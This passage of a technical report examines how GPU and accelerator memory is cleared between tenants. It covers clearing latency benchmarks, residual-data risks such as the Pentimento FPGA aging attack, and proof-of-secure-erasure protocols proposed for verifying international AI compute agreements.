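The next table sets the results for 4 GiB beside the lower bound, calculated here from each device's listed bandwidth.

| Device | Lower bound | GPU zeroing, one step at a time | UMLoad |
|---|---|---|---|
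| Intel Core Ultra 9 185H | 48 ms | 179.41 ms | about 75 ms |
| AMD Ryzen AI 9 HX 370 | 36 ms | 63.30 ms | 52.17 ms |
| NVIDIA Jetson AGX Orin | 21 ms | 59.76 ms | 25.96 ms |

On the Orin, UMLoad comes within about a quarter of the bound, and the pages still contain zeros before any program can use them. The Intel device is further from the bound because its GPU alone took 74 milliseconds to write the zeros, at about 65% of the listed bandwidth. Its CPU also has to flush caches over the whole range. Flushing accounts for much of the 179-millisecond figure for running the steps one at a time, but UMLoad does it while the GPU is writing.

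The method doesn't suit small requests. UMLoad leaves requests below 8 MiB to the CPU, so it would not use the GPU to zero a single 5 MiB KV block.

These times don't apply directly to an accelerator with HBM. An H100 could in principle overwrite 4 GiB in 1.3 milliseconds, and CPU work like that on the Orin would take many times as long as the writing. Much of that work comes from getting pages from the operating system, which a driver that manages its own HBM doesn't need to do. Any overhead that remains would still take up a larger share of the clearing time on faster memory.

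### Synchronous, background and tracked clearing

A driver can clear memory synchronously, while the program that requested it waits. This is the easiest method to reason about, because no program receives the memory until the fill has finished. On an H100, it would add at least 0.32 milliseconds to a 1 GiB allocation. That delay is tolerable for a server that allocates its memory once and keeps it for days, but it would noticeably slow a program that allocates and frees large buffers many times a second.

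Background clearing can spare the next owner the wait at allocation, but it uses some of the host's time and memory bandwidth. In 2023, Kuehling raised the possibility that it could also delay the old owner, which would only move the wait to release.

AMD's developers have found that clearing memory on allocation adds latency and that wiping it on release causes CPU spikes. Deucher's patch note gives no measurements of either, so we can't tell from their experience which method is better. UMLoad's breakdown suggests that such spikes could come from the CPU work around a GPU fill, which can be substantial.

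Tracking lets the driver skip pages it has already cleared, as long as its records are right. The clear-tracking bug in AMD's driver showed that they can be wrong.

Tracking would mainly save latency, since clearing uses so little bandwidth. For an accelerator whose memory passes to a new tenant once a minute, it would save at most 0.04% of the bandwidth. An operator who cares more about certainty than allocation speed could do without the records and clear everything twice. On the B300, an extra synchronous wipe would lengthen the 1 GiB cycle by roughly a third, from about 0.88 to 1.16 milliseconds, if the driver achieved the write speed measured from one chip.

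Programs can also avoid waiting by keeping their own memory pool. On Blackwell, this removed almost all the extra time that localized memory took. But a server that reuses its pool for different customers bypasses the driver's wipe, so it has to wipe the memory itself.

### When clean memory runs out

Background clearing hides the delay only while the driver has clean pages to give out. Suppose programs free and request memory at a rate f, and the driver clears it at a slower rate c. The reserve of clean memory, R, shrinks by f − c every second and lasts for

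R ÷ (f − c)

seconds.

An H100's driver might limit background clearing to 100 GB/s, about 3% of the memory bandwidth, to avoid slowing other jobs. If the GPU has 10 GB of clean memory at the start of a burst in which programs free and request 150 GB every second, that reserve shrinks by 50 GB/s and runs out after 0.2 seconds. A program that then requests 1 GB has to wait 10 milliseconds while the driver clears that memory at 100 GB/s, even if no other request is ahead of it.

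The driver could clear memory faster once the reserve is empty. At full bandwidth, clearing the same 1 GB takes 0.3 milliseconds, but other programs cannot access the memory during that time. Limiting background clearing spares those programs the wait but can delay a new owner, and a well-designed driver would relax the limit when a new owner is waiting.

Even a short burst can cause this. If one tenant leaves and the next immediately asks for the whole card, the driver starts with no clean memory. The new tenant waits at least 24 milliseconds, or 0.8 seconds if the driver keeps to its limit of 100 GB/s.

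When UMLoad runs short of zeroed pages, it still accepts an allocation request immediately, records how many pages it will need and starts zeroing them in the background. Before the GPU uses the buffer, UMLoad checks that the pages are ready and waits if they aren't. The program can do other work in the meantime, but it can't reach a page that still holds old data.

### Clearing inside the memory chips

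All these methods send zeros across the connection between the processor and the memory. DRAM could in principle clear itself. Fang and colleagues describe how the chip copies a whole row of cells into a row buffer before it reads or changes any part of that row. An ordinary write then sends the new data to the row buffer a small piece at a time.

RowClone, a design that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Intel published in 2013, uses the row buffer to copy an entire row at once. The chip keeps one row full of zeros. To clear another row, it loads the zeros into the row buffer and then connects the buffer to that row, which overwrites the old contents without moving any data off the chip. The researchers estimated that this would zero a 4 KB page about six times as fast as ordinary writes and use about a fortieth of the energy.

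Later work extended the idea to several rows. In 2024, a group at ETH Zurich reported that ordinary DDR4 chips could copy one row to as many as 31 others in a single operation if the memory controller sent commands with timings outside the specification. The success rate was just under 100%. A deterministic guarantee fails if even a few cells keep their old values, so the system would have to check the result or use chips whose maker guaranteed the operation.

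No accelerator is known to clear memory inside the DRAM itself. UMLoad uses the copy engine on AMD and Intel hardware and the compute cores on NVIDIA hardware, and both clear memory with ordinary writes of zeros. In 2013, Di Pietro and colleagues thought that fast zeroing in hardware would probably be the most practical solution, but they expected a new mechanism in graphics memory to require a redesign and raise the price.

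The driver would also need to know how pages map to physical rows. Wahlgren and colleagues note that the MI300A spreads successive 4 KiB pages over eight stacks of memory. A command to clear one large buffer would have to reach all eight stacks without clearing any row that also held another tenant's data.

If the sixfold speed-up applied to HBM, clearing an H100's memory would take about 4 milliseconds. This would shorten waits when the reserve is empty and reduce interference with running jobs, but it would hardly change the average overhead, which is already close to zero.

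### Average cost and worst-case delay

The 0.04% figure is an average, which can hide long waits on a few requests, and an operator who promises a response time has to plan for the slowest case. With several GPUs and threads allocating at once on Blackwell, a 1 GiB allocation of localized memory took 12 times as long as one of ordinary memory by the main measure, and 17 times as long at the 99th percentile, the level that only one request in a hundred exceeds. The driver's mapping work caused this slowdown, but a queue of pages waiting to be cleared could produce the same pattern.

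How much the worst case matters depends on when memory is reassigned. When a whole GPU passes from one customer to another, a 24-millisecond wait is trivial and no reason to skip the wipe, because the new customer has to load a model before doing anything useful. The fastest SSD in UMLoad's tests could supply 15.75 GB/s. At that rate, filling an H100's memory takes five seconds, over 200 times as long as clearing it.

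The delay from clearing memory is harder to hide while a job is running. A server streaming answers to many users produces a token for each user every few hundredths of a second, so they would notice a pause if it wiped the whole memory, but not if it wiped one KV block. The server can keep the delay small by clearing blocks as conversations end, in batches whose clearing time it has measured, so that no large backlog builds up.

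A deterministic guarantee makes the worst-case wait longer because the system can't skip a wipe that is running late. The driver has to hold the pages back until the fill finishes, which could be indefinitely if the copy engine hangs. The driver therefore needs a time limit after which it refuses the allocation or resets the device. The customer then sees an error or less free memory, but not someone else's data.

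The operator can make such waits rare by keeping enough clean memory in reserve. A burst of T seconds requires a reserve of at least (f − c) × T. In the example above, a one-second burst would need 50 GB, well over half of an H100's memory. If the operator raised the clearing rate from 100 to 150 GB/s, which takes another 1.5% of the bandwidth, the reserve would only have to cover the time between freeing a page and clearing it. Idle accelerator memory is expensive, so it is usually better to use the extra bandwidth to clear pages promptly.

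## Whether erasure can be complete and proved to an outsider

An H100 can overwrite its 80 GB of HBM in a few hundredths of a second, but an overwrite reaches only memory that has an address. Data can survive in reserved regions, in rows the device has retired and, on some chips, in the wear of the circuits. Even after a perfect wipe, a customer or foreign government that distrusts the device needs evidence that the wipe took place, and the device's own report may not be enough.

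### Memory that an overwrite misses

The program that does the erasing has to stay in memory while it runs, so it can't erase itself. Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues accept this as unavoidable and try to keep the program small (*Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, 2024). It can still take up a noticeable share of a small device's memory. Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua tested erasure on microcontrollers, the simple chips in household devices (*Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*, 2025). On one with 264 KB of memory, the hash function BLAKE3 alone occupied almost 25 KB that the device could not erase.

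Erasing all of an accelerator's memory is difficult because the driver, the host's operating system and the firmware of the GPU's security processors all need memory during the wipe. A tenant's commands also can't address the regions reserved for firmware. NVIDIA's reset between tenants covers more than those commands can, but its closed firmware may have gaps that outsiders can't see.

Erasure can also miss retired DRAM rows. DRAM includes spare rows, and when a row becomes faulty, the device can redirect its address to a spare. The old row may keep its contents, and ordinary writes can no longer reach it. This matters little between customers, because the next tenant can't read the old row either. It matters more if the suspect is the device's owner, who might control the redirection and could use spare rows to hide data. Solid-state drives have the same weakness, because they contain more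 flash memory than they make available to the user.

Caches are easier to handle because the device can flush them before it reports that the wipe is complete, as the H100 does at the end of a signed scrub.

Hangs and power cuts can interrupt a wipe. If the copy engine hangs, the pages it had not reached still hold old data, and a driver that counts submitted work as finished will treat those pages as erased. After a power cut, some data may linger in DRAM, and a drive keeps everything the wipe had not reached. The system therefore has to restart the wipe from the beginning before it admits another tenant.

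### Traces in the wiring of cloud FPGAs

All these gaps involve data still stored somewhere as ordinary bits. In *Pentimento*, Drewes, Althoff and colleagues (2023) recovered data from FPGA boards after it was no longer stored that way.

A transistor that holds the same value for a long time ages slightly and switches more slowly. Holding a 1 ages different transistors than holding a 0, so a signal's rising and falling edges slow down by different amounts. When the value changes, the transistors partly recover. An attacker who measures these delays can work out which bit a wire in an FPGA used to carry. A customer can build the measuring circuit from the FPGA's own components. The circuit sends pulses down the wire and records how far they have travelled when a clock ticks.

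The team first tested a new board in an oven at 60°C. They held random bits on 64 wires for 200 hours, then held the opposite bits for another 200. After the first period, the gap between rising and falling delays had shifted by 1 to 2 picoseconds on the shortest wires and by 10 to 11 on the longest, and the direction of the shift depended on the bit. Wires that had held a 1 returned to normal in 30 to 50 hours, while those that had held a 0 took more than 200.

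Drewes and colleagues then repeated the test on boards in Amazon's cloud, which may have been up to four years old. The signal was noisier and much weaker, at most about 0.2 picoseconds on the shortest wires and 2 picoseconds on the longest. In the experiment closest to a real attack, a "victim" held random bits for 200 hours while nobody took measurements. The attacker then set every wire to 0 and measured once an hour for 25 hours. The measurements for wires that had held a 1 drifted away from the rest as those wires recovered. The researchers report that the method works even after Amazon's wipe between customers.

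Zeroing would also set the wires to 0, so it erases the stored bit but starts the recovery that the attacker wants to observe. The attacker needed only a rented board and its normal interface, so the condition of physical effect is not grounds for dismissing this as a laboratory attack.

The attack works only if the victim's secret stays on the same wires for a long time and the attacker knows which wires those are and then obtains the same board. Customers can protect themselves by inverting or moving sensitive values every hour or so. A provider can leave returned boards idle for days or weeks, though that would be expensive.

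So far there is little reason to expect the same attack to work on a GPU. Drewes and colleagues tested the wiring of FPGAs, not DRAM or GPUs, and a GPU tenant can run programs but can't build a new timing circuit on the chip. The team did not attack the FPGA's small memory cells (SRAM) either, because the ageing there was too slight for a cloud customer's sensor to detect. An earlier experiment had recovered data from such cells, but it needed 922 hours of ageing at high temperature and a precise external clock. Other work on traces in SRAM required physical access to the chip.

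GPU registers and caches also use SRAM, but their values change constantly. HBM is more likely to hold constant data, because a server may keep the same model weights there for weeks. However, HBM is DRAM, which stores each bit as charge on a capacitor, and the FPGA results don't show whether a DRAM cell would age in a way that a tenant could measure.

### Why reading back zeros proves little

Suppose a customer asks an operator to zero a GPU, then reads every address and gets only zeros. This is good evidence that the memory was erased if she trusts the firmware and driver. Otherwise it is very weak evidence, because a few lines of code can return a zero for every address while the old data stays in memory. Any other simple pattern has the same weakness, since the device can generate it on demand without storing it.

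A proof of secure erasure fills the memory with data instead of zeros. The party whose device is being tested (the prover) writes values that it can't compress and that take up the whole memory. The party who wants evidence of erasure (the verifier) then asks for the contents of random locations and times the answers. If the prover has kept old data, some of the new values are missing, and it has to recompute them or fetch them from elsewhere within the time limit to answer correctly.

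Perito and Tsudik introduced the idea in 2010 as a way to remove malware from cheap devices. As Gil-Pons and colleagues describe it, the verifier sent a random number as large as the device's memory, and the device returned a short code computed from that number, using the last bits it received as the key. This filled the whole memory, but the security argument was informal. A scheme from 2011 had a formal proof, but its computation grew with the square of the memory size. Another, from 2014, was faster but could guarantee the erasure of only one thirty-second of the memory.

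These schemes depended on the device getting no outside help during the test, which might mean jamming its radio or putting it in a shielded box. Bursuc and colleagues proved that erasure can still be verified when help is available but arrives too slowly. They also state that their protocols are not forensic tools. The proof covers only what the memory holds now, not physical traces like those on the FPGAs.

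In the simplest of the three protocols, the verifier fills the memory with random data and later asks for randomly chosen blocks of that data. This method requires no assumption about a hash function, but it needs a fast connection. At 400 gigabits per second, filling 80 GB would take 1.6 seconds, while filling the 500 TB of memory and storage in a large rack would take almost three hours.

### Values that are slow to rebuild

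The other two protocols send only a short random seed, from which the device computes the filling itself. The danger is that a cheating device could keep the seed, discard the filling and recompute whatever the verifier asks for. Bursuc and colleagues prevent this with a graph, a set of numbered nodes joined by one-way links that never form a loop. The device computes a label for each node n:

L(n) = H(n ‖ L(p₁) ‖ … ‖ L(pₖ))

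H is a hash function, which turns any input into a fixed-length value that nobody can predict without computing it. The nodes p₁ to pₖ are the parents of n, the nodes that link to it, and ‖ joins values end to end. A node without parents gets the hash of its own number. The seed determines the hash function both sides use, so the device can't compute the labels in advance.

If node 9 has parents 4 and 7, the device needs the labels of 4 and 7 to compute the label of 9. A cheater who has discarded only label 9 can rebuild it with a single hash. If she has also discarded the labels of 4 and 7, she has to start from earlier labels and compute a chain of hashes. Adding processors can't speed up a single chain, because each hash needs the result of the one before.

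The graph has to make the chain long enough wherever a label is missing. Bursuc and colleagues constructed graphs with this property, called depth-robustness. If the device should store m labels but keeps only s, at least m − s of the labels that the verifier might request lie at the end of a chain of γ hashes or more. Let q be the number of hashes that a cheater can compute before the time limit. The scheme is secure only if

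q < γ

If q is larger, a cheater can discard labels and rebuild them in time. The device must also compute the labels in little more space than the finished labels occupy, because it can't fill its working space with labels. The graphs that Bursuc and colleagues constructed allow this too.

### How many questions the verifier has to ask

If 1% of the labels are missing and the cheater can't rebuild them in time, each random challenge has a 99% chance of landing on a label that she still has. The chance that 500 challenges find at least one missing label is

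1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

On an 80 GB device, however, 1% is 800 MB, which is enough room for a small model or a great many conversations. Smaller hiding places take far more challenges to find. The following figures assume 32-byte labels:

| Old data kept on an 80 GB device | Chance that 500 challenges detect it | Challenges needed for 99.3% |
|---|---|---|
| 800 MB | 99.3% | 500 |
| 80 MB | 39% | about 5,000 |
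| 1 MB | 0.6% | about 400,000 |
| One 32-byte key | 0.00002% | about 12.5 billion |

At one challenge per millisecond, finding the missing megabyte would take about seven minutes, and finding the key would take almost five months. The test is therefore good at detecting large amounts of hidden data, but it can't prove that every cell is clear, which a deterministic guarantee requires.

The mathematical proof is also weaker when a device hides only a small share of its memory. Bursuc and colleagues show that a cheater who keeps a share s/m of the labels passes r challenges with probability roughly (s/m)ʳ. In their example, a device with 100 KB of memory needs 112 challenges to reduce the chance of hiding 6 KB to one in a thousand. This bound assumes the cheater never guesses, which they consider plausible but can't enforce.

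In the bound for an unrestricted cheater, each label counts as only w − log₂ m − log₂ q bits instead of its full length w, where m is the number of labels and q is the number of hashes the cheater can compute before the time limit. With 130 GiB of memory, 32-byte labels and q = 40,900, that is about 209 bits instead of 256, so the bound guarantees nothing unless the cheater has held back more than about 18% of the memory. Bursuc and colleagues leave closing this gap to future work.

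Gil-Pons and colleagues tested seven protocols on three microcontrollers, and none was best in every setting. They used 71 challenges for the three protocols from Bursuc's team, enough to guarantee with 99.9% probability that the device had erased 90% of the memory under test. Guaranteeing that it had erased 99% would have taken hundreds of challenges. The faster of the two graph protocols needed 7.2 seconds to erase 8 KB on the quickest device. Filling the memory took 0.6 seconds of that, and most of the rest went on sending challenges and answers over Bluetooth. An accelerator has millions of times as much memory and a fast network, so filling the memory takes longest there.

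### Amodo Design's tests on H200 hardware

Engineers at Amodo Design tried the graph protocol on a server with NVIDIA H200 GPUs in 2026. *Memory Wipes*, by samdorey, reports the results and corrects an earlier version, which had left out part of the requirement that the device store only labels that are slow to rebuild.

Meeting that requirement takes a lot of computation, because most labels in the graph are used only to compute others. To fill 130 GiB, the device has to store about 4.4 billion 32-byte labels but compute about 9.1 trillion, some 2,084 times as many. The processor could compute 40.9 million hashes per second, which gave a first estimate of 61 hours.

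The team reduced this by splitting the memory into chunks, each with its own graph. The graphs can be smaller as long as γ stays above q. The team assumed a time limit of 1 millisecond, in which the processor can compute 40,900 hashes. Their graphs allow only powers of two for γ, so they chose 65,536 for the host's memory. Smaller graphs need fewer intermediate labels for each label stored. By the post's rule of thumb, the saving should be roughly fourfold here, so most of the speed-up probably came from computing many chunks at once on 32 processor threads.

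From these tests, samdorey estimates that wiping a GB200 compute tray, a server unit with newer NVIDIA GPUs, would take about 43 minutes (2,565 seconds), excluding its disks. The team scaled this figure up from the H200 server and had not yet calculated how long the challenges would take. Computing the hashes takes nearly all of the time, since just zeroing the GPUs' memory would take a fraction of a second.

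Including disks raises the estimate to about 24 hours. The team filled a 1 TB drive advertised to write at 4,000 MB/s. The speed dropped sharply after about 12 GiB, and the average for the whole drive was 160 MiB/s. The estimate applies that average to the 15 TB in a GB200 system. It is probably too high, because it rests on a single older drive and the system might be able to write to several drives at once.

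The security margin is narrow. With γ at 65,536 and q at 40,900, a cheater whose hardware computed hash chains 1.6 times as fast could rebuild missing labels within the 1-millisecond time limit. A shorter limit would widen the margin, and samdorey considers 1 millisecond a safe overestimate of the delay on a data-centre network. The team also uses different hash functions for the processor and the GPU, so that neither can easily compute the other's labels.

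The processor's hash function, built from the AES cipher, needs closer study. The proof by Bursuc and colleagues treats the hash as perfectly unpredictable, but the prover must know the AES key to compute the labels, and anyone who knows the key can also run AES backwards. A cheater might therefore be able to recover a discarded label from a later one.

Some memory must stay unwiped because it holds the operating system, GPU drivers and keys. The team aims to keep these below 1 GiB in total by using a minimal version of Linux. On a test computer with 2 GB of memory, they wiped more than 1,900 MB. An unwiped 1 GiB is less than 1% of an H200's memory, but it could hold a model with about 500 million parameters. Network switches also have memory, and the team has not yet worked out how to wipe it.

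### Checking declared AI work between rivals

A cloud provider that trusts its own GPUs has no reason to spend 43 minutes clearing memory when a reset is much faster. Amodo's engineers have in mind a customer who does not trust the GPUs. Cankaya's Machine Intelligence Research Institute working paper, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, considers how rival states such as the United States and China could check that each keeps to an agreement on AI. The agreement might ban certain uses and require the states to declare every model they train.

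The main instrument would be network taps. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes putting them on every data-carrying wire between a cluster and the outside world. The taps would record hashes of the traffic, and an auditor could later demand the data behind any hash and have a secure facility check it. But the taps would not record data that stays inside the cluster, so an operator could run an undeclared job there, keep the results in memory and continue the job later.

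Wiping the cluster destroys those results. Afterwards, everything in memory should have arrived through the taps or been computed from data that did. An auditor can then compare the declared work with the recorded traffic and recompute samples of that work. According to samdorey, wipes help verify that the declarations are complete if the parties also use taps, recomputation and protection against hidden communication channels.

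The verifier has to wipe all the devices at once. Suppose a cluster has two trays, A and B, and the operator wants to keep a hidden file. If the verifier wipes A first, the operator moves the file to B, then moves it back to A before the verifier wipes B. Both trays pass the test, and the file survives. If both trays are full of the verifier's data at the same moment, the operator has nowhere to put the file. The same applies to the disks within a tray.

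The time limit alone can't stop a cheater from fetching data from a neighbouring machine. Cankaya estimates that reading DRAM in the same server takes about 70 to 200 nanoseconds and fetching data directly from another server's memory takes about 1 to 2 microseconds. A cheater could do hundreds of these fetches within Amodo's 1-millisecond limit. The limit prevents recomputation, but the verifier also has to fill the neighbouring machines' memory or disconnect those machines. A much tighter limit might detect the fetches, but Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a probe on the network can tell one server's DRAM from another's.

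*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) proposes a related test for individual GPUs. The verifier places a large random dataset in HBM, then requests a hash at an unpredictable moment. Computing the hash requires reading scattered parts of the dataset, so a slow answer suggests that the operator has moved the dataset out of HBM to make room for something else.

A test that works only with high probability may be good enough to deter a state from hiding a training run. Cankaya assumes that a state would cheat only if it expected to remain undetected, so the chance of being caught multiplied by the harm from being caught has to exceed the expected gain. A hidden training run large enough to matter would also need far more memory than the few megabytes a test might miss. A patient whose medical record is in those megabytes needs the deterministic guarantee, because deterrence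 doesn't help them.

False alarms could also undermine an agreement, because a wrong answer caused by a cosmic ray flipping a bit looks the same as one caused by cheating. Cankaya wants the parties to measure how often accidental errors occur and to agree in advance how to investigate a failed check.

### Proof of erasure compared with attestation

Attestation is much faster than a proof of erasure, but the customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer. NVIDIA says attestation is typically done once, at start-up, before the tenant's virtual machine receives secrets such as the key to a model. Attestation therefore gives the customer reason to expect that the firmware will clear the data later, but it does not show that the firmware did so.

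Cankaya doubts that rival states would accept such evidence. Each would have to believe that a commercial manufacturer could withstand foreign governments and would refuse to help its own. A proof of erasure doesn't require trust in the prover's chips, but the verifier has to know how much memory the device really has and how fast the prover can compute hashes, and has to be sure that no other machine is helping. Inspectors have to establish some of this on site.

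The two methods also support different parts of a deterministic guarantee:

| Condition | Attestation | Proof of secure erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Only as good as the firmware's list of places to clear | Tested by sampling, except for the unwipeable remainder and hidden capacity |
| Order | Holds if the firmware keeps new users out until clearing ends | Shows that the old data has gone by the time of the test; the operator still has to keep new users out until then |
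| No bypass | Detects a host that has replaced the firmware, but not a mistake in the official version | Tests the result, so a skipped wipe shows up whatever the cause, unless the missing data is small or another machine helps |
| Physical effect | Inferred from what the firmware should do | Shows that new values occupy the memory, but not that physical traces have gone |

A proof of erasure doesn't rule out copies made before the test. An operator can save a customer's prompts to a disk elsewhere, wipe the GPU and pass every challenge. Attestation is more useful here because it can show that the GPU is in confidential mode, which blocks the host from reading the prompts. An agreement between states relies on network taps and inspectors at the door to prevent such copies.
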